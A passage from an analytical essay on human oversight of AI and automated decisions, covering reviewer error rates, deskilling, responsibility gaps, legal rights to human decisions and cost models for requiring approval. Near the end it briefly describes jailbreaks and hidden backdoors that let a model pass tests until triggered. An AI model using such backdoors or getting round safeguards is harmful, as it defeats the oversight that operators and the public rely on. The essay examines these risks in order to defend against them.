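errors after review = *N* × (*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*)

If the reviewer catches 70% of the errors but wrongly changes 1% of the correct results, 33 errors remain and the reviewer adds about 1,099 new ones. To reduce the total, the reviewer would have to wrongly change fewer than about one in 1,400 correct results. Few people can judge a case that reliably in under a minute. This helps explain why people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone.

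One option is to let the reviewer stop a result and refer it to someone else, but not replace it. A wrong intervention then causes a delay, which is acceptable for a prescription renewal but not for a defibrillator's shock.

A better machine is worth having even if it makes the reviewer less attentive. If the machine made a tenth as many errors and the reviewer caught 30% of them rather than 70%, about 8 errors a year would get through instead of 33. But it would be a mistake to approve a machine on the assumption that the reviewer will still catch 70%.

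### Losing skill after using AI

Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual control, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. A study of colonoscopy suggests that people who already have a skill can quickly lose some of it.

Four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

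The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The doctors may also have searched less thoroughly because they had got used to waiting for the software's marks. With that much experience, they had probably not forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Less thorough searching would be easier to reverse than lost knowledge, but it would harm patients just as much when the software was unavailable.

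People can also stop reasoning for themselves while the machine is available. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* credits Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school with the term "cognitive surrender", which describes a person who "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". Shaw and Nave gave participants reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong. In their first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Paying for correct answers and giving immediate feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it.

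These were short puzzles with little at stake, and an engineer on shift has more reason to think carefully. But the participants had everything they needed to find the right answer, and a reviewer of a complex AI recommendation often does not.

### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people cannot do what the policies require, for reasons similar to those in the experiments, and that the policies do harm by making a poor system look safe. An agency can buy software that would be hard to defend on its own, have an official sign each decision, and answer critics by pointing to the official. This distracts from whether the agency should be using the software at all.

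Before an agency adopts a system, Green wants it to show that the software is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review that case and a democratic body to have to approve it, and he does not conclude that machines should decide alone.

One reply is that weak oversight is a design fault, which engineers can find and correct. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, accept that what they call "nominal human control" is a real danger. They work for the British defence ministry's research laboratory and use six dimensions of control from earlier NATO work:

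- freedom to choose among the possible actions;
- the ability to change what the system does;
- time to decide and intervene;
- understanding of the situation;
- understanding of the system;
- the ability to predict how the system will behave.

An institution could test its reviewers on each of these dimensions. The doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each insurance claim they rejected would fail on time alone. But the paper treats the dimensions as matters of degree and sets no pass mark. It also concedes that people cannot always supervise machines in real time, for example when there are too many machines for the available staff, and that they must then set limits beforehand.

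The reply answers Green's first objection better than his second. Good design can improve a reviewer's chances, but an agency that benefits from appearing to have control has little reason to test whether it does. Green's demand for evidence before adoption would give the agency a reason. The two positions are compatible if the agency tests the oversight before adopting the software and failing the test has consequences. They differ mainly over what those consequences should be, since a designer would want to improve the oversight and Green would be more willing to give up the software.

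### Remedies

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people used AI suggestions to make meals healthier. Some used designs that made them decide before seeing a suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation, but they liked these designs less.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore keeps the reviewer's opinion independent, which helps only if that opinion is good. The method suits a doctor reading a scan better than an official guessing at a stranger's risk of reoffending. It also takes more time, because the reviewer has to work through the whole case.

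People who supervise machines can be tested with planted errors. Airport scanners, for example, insert fake images of weapons into pictures of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. In the example above, planting five errors a day would raise the number the reviewer sees from one every two days to more than five a day. It would also measure the share of errors the reviewer catches, which nobody otherwise knows because missed errors usually stay hidden. If the reviewer caught 70 of the 100 errors planted over 20 days, their true catch rate would probably lie between about 61% and 79%.

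Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted and publishing the machine's real error rate separately should reduce that risk. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards. Those experiments tested image search, however, and planted errors work only if they resemble the machine's real mistakes.

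**Limiting the caseload.** In a small 2015 pilot study, radiologists who read abdominal scans at about twice their normal speed missed major findings in 26.6% of cases, compared with 10% at normal speed. United States federal rules already limit laboratory staff who screen cervical smears to 100 slides in 24 hours, and require a second check of a tenth of the slides they judge normal. A similar limit for people who review AI decisions would be easy to define and check, unlike a requirement that review be "meaningful". But it would remove much of the saving that makes automation attractive, so institutions will be tempted to set the limit too high.

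Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Airline pilots do some of both. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014 and found their hand flying fairly intact even when they had practised little. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Practice should therefore include diagnosing faults as well as working the controls. For the Polish clinics, the equivalent might be doing some colonoscopies without AI, but nobody appears to have tested whether that preserves the skill.

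Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended training people in general strategies for unfamiliar problems. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

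## Moral arguments for keeping a decision human

Some philosophers and lawmakers argue against removing the person from certain decisions, even when the machine makes fewer errors than the person who checks it. Their arguments are based on responsibility, the kind of control people keep, the difference between facts and values, and respect for the people affected.

### The responsibility gap

When a machine does harm, people usually blame its user or its manufacturer, depending on who had control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates this with a candle. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

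Machines that keep learning while they work upset this arrangement. A programmer can inspect every line of a conventional program, but the designer of a neural network can only test it and watch what it does. If the network goes on learning after installation, the test results go out of date. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Nobody programmed it to do that, and the manufacturer could not have removed all such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error.

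Matthias thought society could not do without these machines, so he wanted law and moral practice to adapt. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a stricter conclusion for war. Put together, the argument runs:

1. People can fairly answer for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can predict or control everything it does.
3. The machine cannot answer for anything, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
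4. Some of its actions therefore leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly answer.
5. In a just war, somebody must be able to answer for the deaths.
6. Armies should therefore not let such machines decide whom to kill.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Its programmers could not foresee that choice, and may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but is too young to be held responsible for a killing. It is unfair for the army to hold the commander responsible anyway, but it is also unfair to the dead if nobody is held responsible.

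Critics reply that commanders and makers can answer for what they choose to deploy. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* places the responsibility within the military chain of command. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's review of doctrines that could close the gap. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which commanders would take responsibility beforehand for what a weapon does.

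Sparrow accepts this reply for existing weapons. An officer who fires artillery knows that a shell may land off target and is responsible for the decision to fire. Sparrow rejects the comparison only for machines that really choose their targets, with something like beliefs and desires of their own. A drone that mistakes a tripod for a rifle is not such a machine. An officer who sends it into a city without evidence that it can tell the difference is reckless and can be blamed on that familiar ground.

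A harder case is a thoroughly tested weapon, used within sensible limits, that still kills a civilian. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that death, just as nobody does when a soldier makes a reasonable mistake. Sparrow allows for accidents in war, and objects to weapons for which *typically* nobody can be held responsible. For the machines that armies have now, his argument therefore better supports naming the responsible people before deployment than banning the weapons. Compensation is easier to arrange. The maker of the eye-screening software IDx-DR, for example, accepted liability for its diagnoses.

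### Moral crumple zones

An institution can also name the wrong person as responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died less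 than five minutes after the sensors froze.

American news coverage focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control", a phrase from the official report. The report also blamed training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew, and Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this model because of icing. Elish finds a deeper cause in the certification rules. The rules count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

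The operators at Three Mile Island were treated similarly. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline, although the control room had given the operators misleading information about the cooling water. Operators are not always blamed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, but the manufacturer was blamed. The machine's operators could not have known about the fault, and the story became public only after months of inquiry.

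Elish chose her cases to explain the idea and relied largely on American news coverage, so they do not show how often this happens. The pilots and operators also made serious mistakes. But the aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe, most of which came after her article, fits her account. Prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company.

A legislature that requires a person to approve each decision, so that somebody is responsible, may only give people somebody to blame. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) states the sensible condition that a person must not be given moral tasks that are impossible to carry out. A car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a dangerous situation fails to meet that condition.

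### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to specify what kind of control would make responsibility fair. They adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Their argument can be set out as follows:

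1. People should remain morally responsible for grave decisions, such as the use of lethal force.
2. Being present, or pressing a button, does not give a person enough control to be responsible.
3. People have enough control only if the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation (*tracking*), and if at least one person who designs or uses it understands it and accepts responsibility for it (*tracing*).
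4. People should therefore delegate a grave decision only to a system that meets both conditions.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* supports the second step, noting that a person can do little to supervise a system that works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. The third step uses tracking as its test. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends less on who operates the machine than on whether the machine's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change.

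The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had people at the console but still failed both conditions. The most important reason not to fire was that the aircraft was friendly. Without an identification signal from the Tornado, the computer could not respond to that reason and classified the aircraft as it would have classified an enemy on the same path, so the battery failed the tracking condition.

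Tracing failed because the people who understood the system were not the people with authority over it. John Hawley, who had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode, did not command the batteries. The Army had the authority but trained crews to trust the system, and they had neither the time nor the training to question it.

An implanted defibrillator does better without a person approving each shock. A cardiologist who understands the device chooses its settings and is responsible for them, and the device responds to the dangerous heart rhythm it was implanted to treat. But it cannot take account of a dying patient's wish for no more shocks, so someone has to switch it off.

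A system can meet these conditions while responding to bad reasons. For example, an insurer's software might refuse expensive treatment whenever the patient seems unlikely to appeal. The software tracks the company's interests, and a manager understands it and takes responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that only relevant *moral* reasons count, which excludes profit sought in this way. But somebody then has to establish whose reasons, and which of them, are relevant, as *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians, points out. The two conditions are therefore better at explaining why control failed than at certifying that a new system is under control.

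### Choices that should not go to a computer

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA in the 1960s, was alarmed when some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement that people acquire by living a human life. He wanted people to keep any task that demands wisdom. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because what computers *ought* to do does not follow from what they can do.

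Wisdom is hard to define in a regulation. The philosopher Scott Robbins offers a more usable boundary in *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025), which would let machines describe but not evaluate:

1. Some outputs describe the world, and others evaluate it.
2. People can check a description against the facts, but they cannot measure how often an evaluation is right.
3. People judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot provide.
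4. Machines also lack the moral agency to evaluate, and they should not be in a position to change human values.
5. People should therefore not delegate evaluative outputs to machines.

The earlier paper *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (Robbins, 2020) applies the boundary between description and evaluation to image-analysis software. "Man" and "black bag" are descriptions, "bad" is purely evaluative, and "suspicious" is a mix, since it implies both certain behaviour and disapproval of it. Robbins would let the machine report that a man is alone and loitering, but leave a person to decide whether he is suspicious. If the person judges him suspicious only because he is black, others can demand a justification.

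In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson would keep people in the loop where, for example, there is no agreement on the ethics. This would still allow machines to act on ethical principles that people do agree on. A machine would at least apply such a principle consistently to everyone. Robbins could reply that people cannot confirm that an opaque machine is applying the agreed principle rather than something else that usually gives the same answer.

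### Testing the boundary on a triage score

A triage score ranks patients for scarce treatment. Software might forecast that a patient has a 40% chance of surviving with an intensive care bed and 5% without it. That is a description, which doctors can at least partly check against later cases. "This patient should get the bed" is an evaluation. A priority score falls somewhere between. Let *g* be the amount by which the bed raises a patient's chance of survival, and *y* the number of years a survivor could expect to live. A hospital could use:

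score = *g* × *y*ᵏ

*k* sets how much length of life counts. If *k* is 0, length of life does not affect the score, and if *k* is 1, every expected year counts in full. For the two patients competing for the last intensive care bed in the earlier example, *g* is 20 percentage points for A and 35 for B, and *y* is 50 years for A and 12 for B. B gets the bed if *k* is below about 0.39, and A gets it if *k* is higher. No amount of data about past patients could show which value of *k* is right.

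Robbins's test correctly identifies this score as more than a description. But if a hospital committee has openly chosen *k*, the software is applying the committee's evaluation, not making its own. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* lets machines carry out moral decisions that people have already made, which covers this case. Robbins also worries mainly about opaque methods, and anyone can read this formula. A system that learned to rank patients from doctors' past choices would also give some weight to length of life, but nobody would have chosen that weight, and it might be impossible to find.

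A purely descriptive output can also carry a value judgement. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs, which anyone can check against the bills. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The people who decided what the software should predict had mistakenly treated cost as a measure of need, and a rule against evaluative outputs would not have caught their mistake.

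For a triage score, it matters more who chose the values and whether others can inspect them than whether the output sounds like a description.

### Dignity

Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that delegating a grave decision can wrong a person even if the machine reaches the same conclusion as a human expert. Her main examples are judges and doctors, who already have duties to the person in front of them.

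1. A person facing a life-changing decision has a right to recognition as a moral equal from whoever makes it.
2. Giving that recognition requires understanding what the decision means for that person's life and taking responsibility for it.
3. A machine can do neither.
4. Leaving the decision to a machine therefore wrongs the person, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka argues that people who hand such decisions to machines diminish themselves. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence in person has a reason to keep asking whether the law is just. She also objects that software assesses people by statistics about others who resemble them. Doctors do the same when they quote a survival rate, although a good doctor then considers how the patient differs from the average.

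Campaigners against autonomous weapons similarly argue that machines should not decide to kill because they do not understand what a life is. But a mine or an artillery shell does not understand this either. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, concludes that autonomous weapons are no different in this way from weapons that armies already accept.

In his 2007 paper, Sparrow says he thinks mines are wrong for much the same reason as autonomous weapons, since nobody who lays one takes responsibility for who will step on it. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. This answer is less convincing for artillery, because a gunner may never see the people a shell kills. A defender of the dignity argument can say that somebody at least chose the artillery's target, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a single trench has chosen the target in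 much the same way. The dignity argument is stronger against a drone that searches a whole district for people to kill.

The moral argument for keeping a decision human is stronger in courts and hospitals, where there is usually time for a person to listen. Consent also matters. Few people would call an implanted defibrillator an insult to the patient, because the patient agreed to have it, whereas a defendant has not agreed to be sentenced by a machine.

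Requiring a human decision-maker does not guarantee recognition. If reports are right that doctors rejected insurance claims in 1.2 seconds each, those doctors gave the patients no recognition. Susienka doubts that letting officials override a machine would be enough, because they would be under pressure to agree with it.

Supporters of a right to a human decision also have to say how much accuracy they would give up for it. Suppose judges wrongly jail 6 of every 100 defendants, and software would wrongly jail 4. Keeping the judges would then mean wrongly jailing two more people in every 100. Susienka wants public debate to settle which decisions the right should cover. Letting defendants choose between the judge and the software would also respect their dignity, at least where no victim has a stake in the choice.

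### Powers that belong to an office

A separate argument concerns who has the right to decide, whatever the quality of the decision:

1. The law gives some powers, such as sentencing, to office-holders whom the public can identify, question and, in some way, hold to account.
2. A machine cannot hold an office, and the company that built it has not received the power.
3. If the machine decides, nobody with the right to decide has done so.

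In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar position on COMPAS, software that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Judges may consider its scores, but a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. According to Susienka, COMPAS has often become a stand-alone tool in practice, which its designers did not intend.

Requiring a human decision can also hurt the citizen. The Australian Taxation Office sent a man named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the office then said the letter was a mistake. In 2018 the Federal Court ruled by two to one that the letter did not bind the office, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest.

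Legislatures can avoid this problem by authorising automation openly. Since 2017, German law has let public authorities issue fully automated decisions if a statute permits it and the case involves no discretion or judgement. An accountable body has then approved the delegation, and officials still make the choices that worried Weizenbaum.

### Article 22 and the right to contest

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a limited right to a human decision. Article 22 protects them from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and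 contest the result.

An organisation could get around the word "solely" by having someone sign off on the machine's decision. To prevent this, European data protection authorities have issued guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, whose scores estimate how likely people are to repay. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The score is a description in Robbins's sense, but the court considered how the lender used it.

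Where an exception applies, a person may become involved only after the machine has decided, and only if somebody objects. Patients in American Medicare plans appealed fewer than 12% of refusals, which suggests that many people will not object. A right to object afterwards also helps only if the decision can be reversed, which is possible when a bank refuses a loan but not when a weapon kills someone.

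## Sorting decisions by harm, time and proven reliability

A right to a human decision covers only some choices, and institutions sort most of the rest by risk. The usual criteria are less precise than they sound. "Irreversible" applies to a mistaken missile launch, but also to the death of a patient whose defibrillator delayed a shock until someone approved it. Officials can apply a criterion only if it comes with a question they can answer at least roughly.

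| Criterion | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Irreversibility | How long it would take to undo a wrong action, and to undo the harm from failing to act |
| Scale | How many people one error could harm before someone stopped it |
| Time available | How long a person has between the first usable warning and the last moment when acting still helps |
| Proven reliability | The highest failure rate that the tests do not rule out |
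| Exposure to adversaries | Who would gain from an error, and whether they can influence the machine's inputs |
| Shared failures | How many copies would make the same mistake in the same situation |

Officials can easily exaggerate the scale of a possible harm. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish severe harm from permanent harm, and want separate evidence that a failure would start, spread, escape intervention and leave no way to recover. Asking for this kind of evidence is useful for smaller disasters too. Someone who calls an error in a grid's software catastrophic should be able to explain how it would spread and why nobody could stop it.

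A short deadline is also limited evidence for leaving a decision to a machine. Chin and colleagues list too little reaction time among the ways people lose control, so a deadline of a few seconds shows that a person cannot handle the case, but not that the machine can.

### What approval prevents and what it causes

Suppose a machine watches for emergencies and can respond to them. A rule that a person must approve each response prevents some false actions, but it also delays or blocks some necessary ones. To compare the two effects, let:

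- *p* be the chance that an emergency is real;
- *f* be the false-alarm rate, the chance that the machine responds when there is no emergency;
- *m* be the miss rate, the chance that it fails to detect a real one;
- *c* be the share of false alarms that the reviewer catches;
- *d* be the chance that approval comes too late;
- *w* be the chance that a reviewer who answers in time wrongly refuses.

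Approval prevents harm when there is no emergency, the machine proposes to act anyway, and the reviewer stops it. It causes harm when the emergency is real and the machine has detected it, but the approval comes too late or the reviewer refuses. If the machine misses the emergency, it proposes nothing, so the rule makes no difference. Multiplying the chances by the costs shows that requiring approval lowers the expected loss when:

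(1 − *p*) × *f* × *c* × cost of false action > *p* × (1 − *m*) × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *w*) × cost of inaction

This leaves out the reviewer's pay, and any emergency that a person notices after the machine has missed it.

### A relay and a missile launch

All the numbers in this table are invented. The costs are in arbitrary units, which differ between the two columns.

| | Grid relay | Launch on warning |
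|---|---|---|
| One case | A disturbance on a line | A year |
| Real emergency (*p*) | 50% | 0.1% |
| False alarm (*f*) | 1% | 1% |
| Miss (*m*) | 0.1% | 5% |
| False alarms caught (*c*) | 90% | 95% |
| Approval too late (*d*) | 99.9% | 30% |
| Wrong refusal (*w*) | 1% | 20% |
| Cost of false action | 1 | 100 |
| Cost of inaction | 100 | 5 |
| **Harm that approval prevents** | 0.0045 | 0.949 |
| **Harm that approval causes** | 49.9 | 0.002 |

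Requiring human approval before the relay acts would cause about 11,000 times as much harm as it prevented. Nobody can respond within a tenth of a second, so the requirement would effectively switch the relay off.

Even if the operator always had enough time, which is unrealistic, requiring approval would cause 111 times as much harm as it prevented, because one wrong refusal in 100 would leave damaged lines connected. Approval would do more good than harm only if a needless trip did more than 111 units of harm, slightly more than leaving a fault in place. That is possible on an overloaded grid, where losing a sound line can start a blackout, as in Ohio in 2003. Since the operator does not have time to approve each trip, engineers have to lower the false-alarm rate with better settings instead.

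The launch example leads to the opposite conclusion. A false action there means starting a nuclear war by mistake. Inaction during a real attack does much less harm, because the country loses its missiles in silos but can still retaliate from submarines. In the next table, one number changes at a time.

| Change to the launch example | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Approval worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
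| The reviewer catches only 5% of false alarms | 0.050 | 0.002 | Yes |
| The country has no submarines, so inaction costs 100 | 0.949 | 0.042 | Yes |
| The chance of attack is 35% a year | 0.618 | 0.732 | No |
| The machine gives one false alarm in 100,000 years | 0.0009 | 0.002 | No |

With the other numbers unchanged, the answer is reversed if the chance of an attack exceeds about 31% a year, or if the machine gives fewer than one false alarm in about 45,000 years.

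Even perfect deterrence would justify an automatic "dead hand" only if the machine gave a false alarm less than about once in 1,000 years. The earlier comparison treats the chance of attack as fixed, whereas supporters expect automation to deter attackers. If it deterred every attack, and each attack would have done 100 units of harm, it would prevent about 0.1 units of harm a year. That is much less than the 0.95 units a year it would cause through false launches that a reviewer would have stopped.

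The example also shows that even a poor reviewer is worth having when a false action does so much harm, provided the reviewer catches some false alarms. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asks what "in the loop" means if the president's only source of information is screens driven by a chatbot model. The president could then miss almost every false alarm.

### How much a clean test record proves

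The launch comparison depends on a false-alarm rate that somebody would have to demonstrate. If a machine fails in a share *q* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the trials leave plausible:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be 1%. In the defibrillator trial, the software detected all 92 shockable episodes, so the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3 ÷ 92, or 3.3%. The exact calculation gives 3.2%, which matches the trial's lower confidence limit of 96.8% for sensitivity. If the machine fails once in *n* trials, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

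The owner of a launch system would need about 136,000 years without a false alarm to show that it gives fewer than one in 45,000 years. After 66 years without one, roughly the time since the false alarm at Thule, a rate of 4.5% a year would still be plausible. Missed attacks are even harder to assess because, with no nuclear attack to test the system on, the data do not rule out any miss rate.

Simulated attacks test a system only against what their designers imagined. Trials must also be independent to count. Repeating the same 1,000 scenarios ten times does not make 10,000 trials, and a hundred warning centres that receive data from the same satellites do not gain a hundred years of experience in one year. A substantial software update arguably resets the count of trials to zero.

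The bound does not hold when an opponent chooses the cases. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, points out that people find "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, by deliberate search. A weakness that appears once in a billion random inputs may be the first one an attacker uses. Sharma and Pursiainen describe hidden backdoors that leave a model working normally until a particular trigger activates them, which implies that an attacker may have intended the model to pass its tests flawlessly.

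The OECD article therefore argues that developers should have to prove in advance that a system will stay within its limits, as nuclear plant operators must. It acknowledges that developers of systems built on large language models "probably" cannot do this yet. Under that standard, such a model could not be allowed to control anything where a deliberate error would be disastrous, however well it performed in ordinary tests. A utility could still use the model for advice, or put a simple, testable limit on what the model can do.

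### Failures that copies share

Nuclear engineers demonstrate low failure rates by testing the parts and calculating how often several would fail together, rather than by waiting millions of years. In the earlier reactor example, four sets of sensors each missed one danger in 100. Assuming the sets failed independently, the reactor failed to shut down in about 4 in a million dangers. If one miss in ten has a cause that affects all four sets, such as the same faulty calibration, the reactor fails to shut down in about one in 1,000 dangers, roughly 250 times as often.

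Copies of one AI system can share every flaw. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same software, and it makes a dangerous error one night in 10,000. If the errors are independent, an error occurs at one of the hospitals about every ten nights. If all the hospitals fail together, they do so once every 10,000 nights on average. The average number of errors is the same, but a health service can cope with one failing hospital far more easily than with 1,000. If the hospitals fail together, there is also about a 61% chance that no problem will appear in the first 5,000 nights.

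An expected-loss calculation treats 1,000 simultaneous errors the same as 1,000 separate ones unless it assigns a greater loss to the simultaneous errors. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. Their argument is conceptual and they give no measured rate, but a mild version occurred in San Francisco in 2025, when Waymo's cars all requested help from the same remote staff during a power cut. Institutions can reduce the danger by using different suppliers and updating a few copies at a time. A reviewer who consults the same model the machine uses does not provide an independent check.

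### When a rival automates

Competition changes the comparison because it makes approval more likely to come too late. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an army has a weapon that picks targets from approaching vehicles, half of which are hostile. The software marks 5% of friendly vehicles as hostile and misses 5% of hostile ones. The reviewer catches 60% of the false alarms, wrongly refuses 5% of real targets and answers too late in 5% of cases. Destroying a friendly vehicle does 20 units of harm, and failing to fire at a hostile one does 5.

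Approval then prevents 0.30 units of harm per vehicle and causes 0.23, so it is worthwhile. If the enemy automates and fires sooner, approval comes too late in 30% of cases and the harm it causes rises to 0.80 units. Approval stops being worthwhile once it comes too late in about 8% of cases, even though the software is no better at recognising friendly vehicles. If the first army also drops approval, the enemy has even less reason to restore its own. Both armies then destroy more of their own vehicles, and neither gains a lasting advantage in speed.

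The same time pressure is not enough to justify automating the nuclear launch in the earlier example. Even if human approval came too late in 90% of attacks and inaction did ten times as much harm, requiring approval would still prevent about 22 times as much harm as it caused.

An agreement to keep people in charge could remove the pressure, but only if each side believed the other was complying. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a discussion among 76 experts in London, says inspectors probably couldn't tell whether a person is really reviewing a machine's proposals or just approving them. It also describes a civilian version of the pressure, in which governments may resist limits on AI in infrastructure because adopting it slowly could be costly.

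The United States and China, the countries that matter most to such an agreement, have not accepted one. In September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI should remain under human direction, oversight and control, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown, but neither the United States nor China signed. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told the General Assembly the same month that his government "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI.

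### Ways to buy time

An institution can often change the numbers in the comparison instead of choosing between slow approval and a machine acting alone.

A mistaken action does less harm if its first step is reversible. A bank's software can hold a suspicious payment for an hour, and a grid controller can connect equipment that an operator can later disconnect. The machine takes this step alone, and a person decides whether to take any irreversible one. But a reversible step may still provoke someone else. A government can recall bombers that took off on a warning, but a rival that sees them may begin preparing to attack.

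Delay does less harm if the system has a safe default state that it enters when nobody responds. A reactor can shut down, and a driverless car can usually stop. The default is safe only in the conditions its designers expected, and Cruise's designers had not expected a pedestrian to be trapped under the car. An aircraft in flight has no safe default state, so a person or a machine must keep flying it.

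Requiring two people to approve an action catches more false alarms than requiring one, but it also causes more delay and more wrong refusals. If each reviewer catches 70% of false alarms and wrongly blocks action in 5% of real emergencies, two reviewers who judge independently and must both agree will catch 91% of false alarms and block action in almost 10% of real emergencies. If both read the same summary on the same screen, the second reviewer mostly adds delay. Two-person approval would be useless for a relay, but it suits a missile launch if the reviewers have separate evidence.

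Some rules can work only if governments give themselves more time in this way. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, would forbid AI to start or authorise the use of nuclear weapons and require that people can review and override AI outputs "even under severe time pressure". A government with five minutes to launch its missiles cannot meet this standard just by installing an override; it would also have to protect its forces well enough to let the deadline pass.

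### What the published lists leave out

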